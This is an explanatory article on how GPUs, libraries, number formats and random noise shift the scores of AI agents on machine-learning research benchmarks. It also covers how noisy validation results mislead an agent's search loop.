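# Hardware and environment effects on scores in machine learning research tasks

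## How the machine enters the score of an ML research task

A machine learning (ML) research task is a test in which an AI agent has to train models. The agent is a language model and a scaffold, the program that lets it run commands, write code and start training jobs. It receives data, usually some starting code, access to a computer and a time limit. At the end it submits predictions, a trained model or a program, which a grader scores. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a task consists of a starter repository, a written description and a grader, with optional budgets of elapsed time and money. One of its tasks allows 12 hours and $10 in model fees.

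Both the result and the duration of a training job depend on the equipment, whereas an exam answer is right or wrong on any computer. An agent's score therefore reflects both its ability and its environment, meaning everything its code runs on: GPU, processors, memory, drivers, libraries, container, network and limits. Garikaparthi and colleagues point to the most obvious case, in which a run fails because of a missing library or a software conflict rather than a poor idea. The environment also affects the scores of runs that finish without errors.

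### MLE-bench and its machine

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, into tasks for agents. They suggested that the suite could serve as a measure in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is one reason a few points can matter. Each task includes a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. The agent trains models and writes a file of predictions for test cases whose answers it does not have. The grading code scores the file with the competition's own metric and finds where it would have ranked among the human entries. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% in a contest with 1,000 or more teams, but only in the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The headline score is the percentage of attempts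 that earn a medal of any colour.

When a task is scored by medals, a small change in accuracy near a threshold can change the result, while a much larger change far from one has no effect. In a few of the competitions, the top and median human scores are so close that a tiny change in accuracy may decide the medal.

An attempt lasts at most 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of main memory (RAM) and one Nvidia A10. The A10 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once, which suits it to training neural networks. Its own 24 GB of memory has to hold the model, the current batch of data and the intermediate results of training. The agent works inside a container, a package of operating-system files and software that gives programs the same environment on different host machines. That software includes libraries such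 as PyTorch, which translate training code into GPU operations. Different versions of a library may carry out the same instruction at different speeds or with slightly different rounding.

Those figures and at least three repeats of every task make up the recommended setup, which developers do not have to follow. Chan and colleagues ask them to report their hardware and running time, and running times on the public leaderboard do differ. Other suites start from quite different machines. In a comparison by Garikaparthi and colleagues, ResearchGym has 12 GB of GPU memory and a limit of 12 to 24 hours, and MLGym has 640 GB and half an hour.

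### Three kinds of score

MLE-bench uses a *quality score*, which measures how well the trained model predicts, regardless of how long training took, provided the attempt fits within 24 hours. This score depends on anything that can change the trained model, including the type of GPU, the library versions and the random choices made during training. Memory also matters because a model that does not fit cannot train. Chan and colleagues saw agents issue commands that overloaded the machine's disk or RAM, so the system killed the process and the run ended early. The machine's speed affects the score less directly, by changing how many things an agent can try in a day.

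A *speed score* is based on how long a program takes to run. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) give an agent a program that trains GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and ask it to make the program faster. The score is calculated from the time the program takes to bring the model's prediction error down to a fixed target on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. It therefore depends on everything that affects that time, including the GPUs, the connections between them, the processors that feed them data, the library version, and any other job on the same hardware. The tasks follow a series of records set by human programmers. The gain in one of those records came entirely from an upgrade of PyTorch, and Zhao and colleagues left it out. They also timed all the human programs again on their own cluster, so that the agents' and humans' programs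 ran on the same equipment.

*ComputeWise* (2026) times the whole research process and scores an agent by the elapsed time until it reaches a correct answer. Its agents work on a simulated GPU that replays earlier training runs with their recorded timing and results, so variation in real hardware does not affect the score.

A *fixed-time score* measures the quality a model has reached when a time limit runs out. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a language model that has only been pretrained, a test on which to improve it, and 10 hours on one H100. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) allows between 40 and 120 minutes on one Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. The limit can also apply to each experiment instead of the whole run, as in autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent improves training code in a loop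 (Fortune, 2026). Of the three kinds of score, fixed-time scores are affected by the most factors, because they depend on everything that changes the speed of training as well as everything that changes its result. A faster GPU, for example, fits more training steps into the same hour.

Quality scores and fixed-time scores differ in degree, since MLE-bench also has a time limit. The distinction depends on whether the model would still be improving when time runs out.

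### Outcome effects and budget effects

The environment affects the score in two ways. An *outcome effect* occurs when the same training code gives a different result because the environment or the random draw differs. A *budget effect* occurs when a faster or slower environment changes how much work can be done in the same number of hours.

Both can occur in one run. In an invented image-classification contest, a bronze medal needs an accuracy of 0.865. An agent attempts the contest at two sites, where a site is one organisation's environment for running a suite. Site A has the recommended A10, while Site B has a GPU half as fast and a newer version of the training library.

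The agent begins with a small model, which trains for two hours at site A and reaches 0.842. The same script reaches 0.840 at site B. This is an outcome effect: the newer library there adds numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of training steps. The budget effect starts with the script's running time, which is four hours at site B instead of two. After ten hours, the agent at site A has tried four designs. It then trains a final model on full-size images for 12 hours and earns a medal with an accuracy of 0.871. At site B, it has tried only two designs in the same ten hours. The final job would need 24 hours and only 14 remain, so the agent shrinks the images and reaches 0.858, too low for a medal.

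An evaluator could divide the gap of 0.013 by replaying site A's finished code (running it again without the agent) at site B with no time limit. If the replay reaches 0.869, then 0.002 of the gap is an outcome effect and 0.011 is a budget effect. Real cases are messier, because the agent would not make the same choices twice even on one machine, and an evaluator cannot separate the effect of a slow GPU from chance with a single pair of runs.

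A log that Rank and colleagues published shows a budget effect. Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, to write Python functions. It began with about 203,000 training examples. A timeout killed the training job after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it had completed 38% of its steps and had another nine hours to go. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. In its last attempt it used 30,000, and the model solved 37.3% of the test problems. The original job would have needed a GPU more than two and a half times as fast to finish before the timeout.

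That result partly reflects poor planning, because the agent could have timed the first few hundred steps and worked out that the job would take almost 15 hours. An agent that plans carefully loses less on a slow machine than a careless one does, so a budget effect partly reflects ability. More hardware also doesn't always help. When Chan and colleagues varied the hardware for one agent, its score barely changed.

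### Noise that repeats remove, and shifts that they leave

An agent rarely gets the same score twice, even on the same machine. Its language model generates text partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different experiment hours later. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports measurable variation even at temperature 0, which should remove this randomness. It attributes the variation to the environment and the software that runs the model.

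The word "seed" has two meanings in benchmark papers. It can mean the number that starts a program's random generator, where the same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers. It can also mean one repeat of a whole agent run, so the "3 seeds" of Chan and colleagues are three runs per competition. In two of the three studies in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compares coding agents, the seed number is a label that the code never reads.

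Noise of this sort can be large. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs, and the rest to differences between the configurations under test. Most of this noise can come from sources other than the training hardware. *Identical Runs, Different Results* retrained the agents' delivered code from scratch and reproduced the AUC (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) to within about 0.0002 in the runs it checked. The variation between its runs therefore came almost entirely from the agent, its language model and the service that supplied the model. These agents built decision-tree models, though, and retraining a neural network on a GPU may give less consistent scores.

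Averaging over tasks or over repeats shrinks random noise. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a suite of program-optimisation tasks, the reward of one agent on one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, while the score for the whole suite varied by 0.6 to 3.9. For averages over repeats, the usual measure of noise is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the repeats divided by the square root of their number. It estimates how much the average would typically vary if someone did the whole set again. On the image-classification task of Kampa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean accuracy of 0.690 with a standard deviation of 0.018 over five runs, which gives a standard error of 0.008. The results of Chan and colleagues follow the square-root rule quite well. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of attempts with a standard error of 0.5 points over 36 repeats; with 10 repeats,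 on reworded task descriptions, the standard error was 1.0.

All of those repeats ran on one type of machine, however, and here the standard error has a blind spot. A *site effect* is a shift shared by all runs at one site. Write the score of a run as

score = *m* + *b* + *e*

where *m* is the agent's average on the recommended machine, *b* is the shift at the site in question and *e* is the random noise of the single run. Over *n* repeats the average of *e* shrinks towards zero, roughly as 1/√*n*. The shift *b* is the same number every time, so the average of *n* repeats settles on *m* + *b*.

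Suppose an agent would earn medals in 30% of attempts on the recommended machine, and a slower cluster lowers that rate by four percentage points. Three repeats on that cluster give 25.2%, 26.9% and 25.9%. The mean is 26.0% and the standard error is 0.5 points, which looks precise. Yet 30% lies outside even the 95% confidence interval of 23.9% to 28.1%, which for three repeats extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean. Three hundred repeats would narrow the interval further, but it would still center near 26%. The standard error measures only the differences between runs, so it does not reflect a shift that all the runs share.

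Outcome effects and budget effects can each take either form:

| | Differs from run to run, so repeats average it out | Shared by all runs at the site, so repeats leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome effect | A new random seed gives a slightly better or worse model | An older library version rounds differently in every run |
| Budget effect | Another user's job slows the machine during one run | The site's GPU is slower than the recommended one |

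A site effect barely distorts a comparison between two agents at the same site if it lowers both scores equally. *Identical Runs, Different Results* guarded against uneven effects within its own site by having every machine in its two larger studies run every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine could not lower the scores of only one combination. Comparisons across sites lack this safeguard. *TrainExplorer* (2026) ran PostTrainBench on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, while *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) ran the suite's baseline agent on one with 141 GB. The second paper used the same hardware for all its methods, which makes its internal comparison fair in this respect, but comparing its scores with those from *TrainExplorer* also includes any effect of the different GPUs.

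Even at a single site, the shift may differ between agents. In the runs of Kampa and colleagues, six of the seven agents typically used up their time, while Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 stopped after about half of it on average. A slower GPU would have left the six with less training, but Codex could have used its spare time to make up much of the delay. Kampa and colleagues claim comparability only for results under the same budget, hardware and rules, and since they tested a single hardware configuration, nobody knows whether their ranking would hold on another.

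## Why the same training code gives different results

The same training code can give different results on equally fast machines, and even in two runs on the same machine. Some of the differences come from randomness that the programmer included on purpose. Others come from rounding errors in the last digits of a sum, which matter mainly because training amplifies them.

### Seeds, sums and parallel operations

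Training a neural network involves random choices that can differ each time the same code runs. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts in many small steps, start at random values. The script then shuffles the training data and works through it in small batches. Many scripts also alter the examples at random, for instance by mirroring images, or use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Random number generators make these choices, and a generator given a fixed seed makes the same choices in every run. A script may use several generators, and runs will differ if even one has no fixed seed.

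Setting every random seed can make training repeatable on a CPU but often doesn't on a GPU. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared five runs with everything held constant. The networks trained on a CPU made identical predictions, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps and the trained networks disagreed on a significant share of the test examples.

The difference comes from rounding. Training often stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. A sum that needs more digits loses the last ones, and the loss depends on the order of addition. Around 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can hold lie 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. As a result,

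(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

while the same three numbers in another order give

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Sums in training are seldom this lopsided, and changing the order usually affects only the last digit or two. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which such a small difference grows. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders gives two slightly different 32-bit results. The exact sum lies almost halfway between two neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format that many training programs also use, so one result rounds up to 23.391 and the other down to 23.375.

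A program that adds numbers one after another makes the same rounding error every time. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads that run in parallel. In an atomic addition, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Small delays in reading from memory can change the order of these additions, which affects the rounding, so the last digits of the total can differ between runs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small network containing one such operation produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

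### Libraries, GPU types and number formats

A training script rarely specifies how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow pass the work to Nvidia's lower-level libraries, such as cuDNN, which contain several routines for the same operation. Each routine may add the numbers in a different order. According to *Mojo* (2026), the libraries choose a routine by the shape of the data, the batch size and the current state of the GPU, so two consecutive runs of one model may use different routines for the same layer.

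The choice also depends on the software version. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite documentation in which Nvidia does not guarantee identical results across versions of cuDNN, because some routines change between them. The GPU matters for a similar reason. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPU types differ in the number and size of their computing units, so fast code has to divide the same multiplication differently on each. GPU types also differ in the size of their caches, the small fast memories next to the computing units, and cache size affects the timing of the threads.

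A less precise number format can have a larger effect than a different order of operations, because it makes rounding errors bigger. Nvidia GPUs since the A100 generation of 2020, including the A10 in MLE-bench's recommended machine, can multiply matrices in a format called TensorFloat-32 (TF32). It shortens the fractional part of each 32-bit input from 23 binary digits to 10, or about three decimal digits, and adds up the products in 32-bit precision. PyTorch uses TF32 by default for convolutions, the main operation in many image networks, and versions 1.7 to 1.11 also did so for ordinary matrix multiplication. The older V100 doesn't support TF32, so the same script, with every number declared as 32-bit, may calculate with about three digits on one machine and seven on another. The lower precision usually does little harm to neural networks, but it may cause large errors in calculations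 that depend on small differences between large numbers.

### How training enlarges a small difference

Each training step uses the current weights to calculate how to adjust them. If one weight differs slightly between two runs, the network's outputs will differ slightly too, and so will the adjustments to all the other weights. After that step, all the weights differ slightly between the runs.

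Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how fast a tiny difference between training runs grows. They trained a 14-layer image network deterministically on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They then trained it again after changing a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the format allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, after 500 epochs, the gap had almost closed, with the first network at 90.0% and the second at 90.12%.

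The networks still differed, however. A deep network has many different sets of weights that work about equally well, and nothing makes two runs converge on the same one. In a model with only one layer, all runs converge towards a single best solution, and Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change had almost no effect on such a model throughout training.

They also trained the image network 100 times for each source of randomness, letting only that source vary:

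| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Share of test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN's nondeterministic routines, all seeds fixed | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |

In one test, cuDNN's nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%, but over a full training run it produced about as much variation as new initial weights. If the four sources of variation were independent and their effects added up, together they would give a standard deviation of 0.47 points, but the measured figure is 0.26. Any one of them is enough to change the course of training, and the others then add little further variation. For the same reason, fixing the seeds while leaving the GPU nondeterministic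 removes hardly any of the noise in this experiment.

*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) seems to find the opposite. In its experiments, the numerical errors of a GPU were tiny compared with the noise of training on small batches, and switching to deterministic routines made no significant difference to the results. The two findings are compatible if nondeterminism changes which network a run produces but has little effect on the average performance of such networks.

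*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) supports this reading. Its networks' scores varied noticeably from run to run on a particular test set, but would have varied little on the larger population of images from which the test set came. Two networks of equal quality make mistakes on different images, and a finite test set can contain more of one network's mistakes than the other's. A lucky run can therefore win a medal without being any better on new data. The same study found more noise in very short training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.33 points after a single epoch. Agents with little time often rely on short trial runs, so this noise affects their choice of design as well as their final score.

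### Seed noise and tooling noise

Summers and Dinneen used one pair of V100 GPUs. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on several types of GPU. They distinguish algorithmic noise, which comes from the seeds, from tooling noise, which comes from the hardware and software that run the training. For each network, they trained ten models with only the seeds varying, ten with only tooling noise, and ten with both.

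Neither the seeds nor the tooling consistently caused more variation. On the V100, a small network without the usual stabilising layers had a standard deviation of 0.61 points from the seeds and 0.31 from the tooling. ResNet-18, a standard image network, had 0.14 from the seeds and 0.28 from the tooling on a test with 100 categories. These rankings are unreliable, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports a similar result for similar networks. With fixed seeds, the standard deviation was still 74% of its value with different seeds.

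The averages in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments are more informative about site effects. With the same software on all machines, ResNet-18 averaged 93.33% on the P100, 93.34% on the RTX5000 and 93.32% on the V100 in the ten-category test, and 73.37%, 73.30% and 73.42% in the 100-category test. A different GPU changes the rounding in every run, but when the seeds vary too, this apparently doesn't favour one machine over another and mostly gives another draw from the same distribution. All three GPUs are too old for TF32, so the comparison can't show whether that format shifts scores.

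Accuracy on a single category or group can vary much more between runs than overall accuracy does. For ResNet-18 on the 100-category test, the standard deviation for the most variable category was 23 times that of overall accuracy. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the error rate for a group with few positive examples varied up to 4.6 times as much as the rate for the whole test. Scores on a research task that measures detection of something rare can therefore be much noisier than overall accuracy on the same data.

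Seeds and tooling may not be the largest sources of variance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks involving images, text and protein binding. They varied each source of randomness 200 times and also ran every task 200 times with all seeds fixed, to measure the numerical noise alone. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance, and the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. When they repeated the tuning of settings such as the size of each training step, starting from scratch, this caused on average about as much variance as the initial weights. Benchmarks for agents normally use one fixed test set, so repeated runs never reveal the largest of these sources. But the tuning is part of the agent's work and differs between its runs.

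Scores can vary far more in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Breakout, changing one source of randomness at a time over five runs each. The standard deviation of the final scores was 12.4% of the mean when only nondeterministic GPU operations varied, and 43.6% when only the initial weights did. A network in this setting learns from its own play, so a small difference that changes one move also changes the data it trains on next.

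### A range of more than 6% from the environment alone

Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) report much larger figures for the environment's effect in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*. They modified three small example programs from Keras, a library for building neural networks, to run deterministically, so that every run within one environment should give the same result. One program recognises handwritten digits, one sorts film reviews into positive and negative with an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word), and one detects credit-card fraud.

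The 13 hardware environments were four types of Intel processor, six types of AMD processor and three types of Nvidia GPU. The four software environments were containers with two versions of TensorFlow, each packaged once by the TensorFlow team and once by Nvidia with newer supporting libraries. Coakley and colleagues ran each of the three programs five times in every combination of hardware and software, which gave 780 results.

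The digit program exceeded 99% accuracy everywhere. For each of the other two programs, the highest and lowest accuracy differed by more than 6%. The LSTM's range exceeded 8% on GPUs in the TensorFlow team's containers, but there the cause was a bug in the included version of cuDNN that made the results nondeterministic. Nvidia fixed the bug in June 2021, but a container the TensorFlow team released in July 2022 still had it. When Coakley and colleagues rebuilt one of the containers with a newer cuDNN, all three programs gave repeatable results again.

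The study shows that a change of environment can move the accuracy of a deterministic program by several points. The 6-point range is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracies among 52 combinations of hardware and software, so two typical machines need not differ by that much. If the accuracies followed a normal distribution, 52 of them would span about 4.5 standard deviations, while two chosen at random would differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. A range of 6 points would then correspond to a typical difference of about 1.5 points. This is only a rough guide, because Coakley and colleagues do not publish the individual accuracies. A few unusual environments could have caused the whole range while most of the others agreed closely.

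The range is also weak evidence about GPUs in particular, since ten of the 13 hardware environments had none. It doesn't show that one environment is better than another on average, either. Each program ran with a fixed random seed, and differences in rounding can make the same seed lucky on one machine and unlucky on another. With a new seed, the machines' ranking might well change. To find a site effect in the strict sense, Coakley and colleagues would have had to vary the seed within each environment and compare the averages, as Zhuang and colleagues did for three GPUs.

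### Training a language model

Language models go through pre-training, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text, and usually through fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on more specific examples. Most of the recent measurements show little variation in the results of pre-training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the loss, a measure of prediction error, over sets of five runs of a model with 300 million weights. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed between runs, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. Here too, changing both produced less variation than the two separate effects added together.

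*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports that second runs with the same nominal seed differed from the first by at most 0.0029, apparently also in loss. That is smaller than the variation between seeds in the 300-million-weight model, though the models and measures differ. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) also found, to his surprise, that the initial weights mattered quite a lot and randomness in the rest of the training very little. His result disagrees with Summers and Dinneen's table, but he trained only seven extra models to test this, so it remains unclear whether language models really behave differently.

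Test scores after pre-training are fairly stable when averaged over many tasks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three different seeds. The benefit of the method under study varied even less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, because each comparison used the same seed for both versions. Scores on single tasks are less reliable. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran the last tenth of training for a 1.6-billion-weight model three times, on different data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the score on one science test ranged from 73.8 to 75.1. Whole runs can also go wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 pre-training runs to an existing set of small models and found that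 training was highly consistent overall, with a few outliers.

Fine-tuning can be much noisier, which matters more for agents because tasks such as those in PostTrainBench give them only hours. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed between training runs and used a test of 1,000 questions. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the margin of error from the choice of questions, which is about 3.4 points either way. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, over five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

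### Scoring a language model that an agent has trained

When the agent submits a fine-tuned language model, the grader has to run it, and this step (called inference) adds its own noise to the score. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and at temperature 0 it picks the most probable one. If the two most probable tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different token, which can change the final result of a long mathematical solution.

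The rounding depends on the GPU and the inference software for the same reasons as in training. It can also depend on the batch size, the number of questions the software processes together. The libraries may choose a different routine for a different batch size, so the submitted model, with identical weights, can answer a question differently when the grader sends it alone than when the grader sends it with 63 others. On a busy server, the batch size may change from moment to moment.

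In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran already trained models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and amounts of memory. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, one model's accuracy varied by up to 8% between clusters and another's by up to 6%. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so 8% is between two and three problems.

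It is hard to tell how much of this came from the hardware. These models pick tokens partly at random. With 20 different sampling seeds, Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on small tests like this one. By default, they averaged ten runs for each AIME result. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest and lowest averages from five identical clusters would still differ by about 7 points by chance, or nearly 4 if the standard deviation is 5. The observed 8% is therefore weak evidence for a hardware effect of that size, though it does show that two graders' scores for the same model can differ by that much.

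Sampling settings can affect scores as much as hardware does. Across nine models, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved accuracy by up to 15%, and changing top-p, which limits the choice to the more probable tokens, moved it by up to 8%. Papers on reasoning models used different evaluation programs, temperatures and top-p values, so a fine-tuned model's score means little unless the grader fixes them. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. This reduces the random part of the scoring noise but not the noise from training, because all ten runs score the same weights.

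### What deterministic settings guarantee

The command `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use only deterministic routines and stop with an error if an operation has none. If the seeds are also fixed and nothing else in the environment changes, every run should produce exactly the same weights. Nagarajan and colleagues achieved this with their Breakout program. They gave each source of randomness its own seeded generator and compared the weights at intervals during training to confirm they were identical.

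Deterministic training is usually slower, because the fastest routine is often a nondeterministic one. Summers and Dinneen put the loss of speed at about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues measured ten common image networks and found that the slowdown depended heavily on the network and the GPU. On the V100, MobileNet took 1.01 times its normal GPU time and VGG-19 took 1.85 times. The largest slowdown was for a network with large convolutions, which took 7.46 times as long as normal on the older P100, 2.4 times as long on the V100 and about twice as long on the T4. These GPUs date from 2016 to 2018, so the figures may not apply to an A100 or H100. In a task with a time limit, any slowdown also reduces how much training the agent can do, so switching on determinism to remove an outcome effect can create a budget effect.

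Deterministic settings guarantee identical results only on the same type of GPU. A deterministic routine always adds numbers in the same order on one type, but another type has a different number of computing units, which changes the efficient way to divide the work and can therefore change the order. The libraries may also select another routine or compile the code differently. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, and the results still diverged. When Nagarajan and colleagues moved their program to a machine with a different GPU, operating system and library versions, its learning curve changed, although each machine repeated its own curve exactly.

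Exact agreement between GPU types is possible with much more effort. Srivastava and colleagues do each intermediate calculation in a 64-bit format and then round to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Sometimes the two GPUs' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the first machine records which way it rounded in doubtful cases and the second rounds the same way. With this method they reproduced the training of ResNet-50 and GPT-2 exactly on three GPU types. They developed it to check whether a company has trained a model as promised, and an evaluator who only wants a fair score hardly needs it.

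### One draw, repeated

Deterministic training makes a result repeatable, but not necessarily typical. In the Breakout experiment, all five deterministic runs ended with a score of 146.7. Five runs with the same seeds but ordinary GPU routines, which let rounding errors vary, averaged 126.5 with a standard deviation of 15.7. The deterministic score was thus about 1.3 standard deviations above the average with ordinary routines, which the deterministic runs alone would not have shown.

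Bouthillier and colleagues express the problem in a formula. If *k* runs share some fixed random choices, such as a seed, the variance of their average is

σ²/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × ρσ²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run and ρ is the correlation that the shared choices create between runs. If the runs share nothing, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*. If everything is fixed, ρ is 1 and the variance stays at σ² however many runs there are. In between, repeats help only up to a point. With σ at 1 point and ρ at 0.3, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.61 points instead of the 0.32 that independent runs would give, and no number of repeats can bring it below 0.55.

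The second term can be large in practice. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights and kept the data split and tuned settings fixed, 100 runs gave no better an estimate of average performance than two fully independent runs. They therefore recommend varying as many of the random choices as possible. An evaluator can use a different seed for each run and still record it, so that anyone with the same environment can repeat the run exactly.

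## How noisy experiments mislead the agent

An agent bases its decisions on noisy results, so training noise can change the course of a run long before the grader scores anything. Most research agents work in a loop in which they propose an idea, change the code, run it, and use the validation score (a score on data kept out of training) to inform the next idea. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares six such agents on 18 machine learning tasks. After 100 steps, the benchmark takes the code with the best validation score and tests it once on hidden data.

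Karpathy's autoresearch, the simplest of the six agents, keeps a change only if the validation score improves. It did almost as well as the best of the more elaborate agents, with an average improvement of 0.192 compared with 0.193, measured as a share of the range between the worst and best possible scores.

### One lucky run changes the rest of the search

If the old and new code are equally good, a single run of the new code scores better half the time by luck. When that happens, the agent keeps the change, builds its next ideas on it, and compares their scores with the lucky score. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that all work on one shared program, the champion. The paper calls a wrongly kept change "champion pollution" because it corrupts the baseline for every later comparison.

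The agent can also accept harmful changes. Suppose a change makes the model worse by one standard deviation of the noise, and the agent knows the old code's average score exactly. The new run still beats that average about one time in six. When it does, the change looks on average 1.53 standard deviations better than it is, according to Hu and Tang (2026) in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The agent then logs an average gain of about half a standard deviation for a change that caused a loss of one.

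A lucky score can also block real progress, because later changes have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though their experiments don't isolate its effect. It may have affected a test in which Gao and colleagues started autoresearch from a champion that their own agents had reached after 50 experiments. None of autoresearch's 100 changes beat the champion's recorded score. If all the changes had been harmless and the recorded score an ordinary draw, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 101. Either most of the changes made the program worse, which is plausible if it was already well tuned, or the champion's score was partly luck.

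Each decision affects the next, so two runs of the same agent diverge. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) followed 16 runs of two programs that improve an agent's prompts and skills, and rescored every version with eight attempts per task instead of one. Most of the recorded gains disappeared, and the differences between runs grew from round to round. These programs did not train models, but they used the same rule of keeping a change if it scores better.

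### The best of many useless changes

Suppose an agent tries *n* changes that have no real effect, and the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The best score will on average exceed the mean by

*c*(*n*) × *s*

where *c*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. It grows slowly because extreme scores are rare: only one draw in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

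Each Autoresearch experiment trains a small language model for five minutes and measures its validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text. Lower is better. Gao and colleagues repeated five configurations of this task with different seeds and estimated that the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0007. With that much noise, the best of 20 useless changes would look about 0.0013 better than average by chance, and the best of 100 about 0.0018 better. If the code really averages 0.9980, the best score after 100 useless changes would be about 0.9962, but retraining the winning code with new seeds would give 0.9980 again, on average.

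The log would also look like steady progress. The first useless change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original run, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and the hundredth has a 1 in 101 chance of beating all the others. These chances add up to 4.2, so an agent that keeps every apparent improvement would keep about four of its 100 useless changes. The false gain is proportional to *s*, so an environment that doubles the noise also doubles the false gain.

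Real changes usually have some effect, and then part of the winner's advantage is real. If the true effects have a standard deviation of *d*, and the noise is independent of them, the real share is

*d*² / (*d*² + *s*²)

With *d* and *s* both at 0.0007, the best of 20 changes appears to be 0.0018 better than the average change but is really 0.0009 better. Hu and Tang checked this kind of prediction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. When the winning rewrite was chosen using 16 questions, its real advantage over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. Over whole runs, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when 16 questions were used, and 1 to 5 points higher when 256 were used. Much of the noise in these experiments came from the small number of questions, and none of it came from training.

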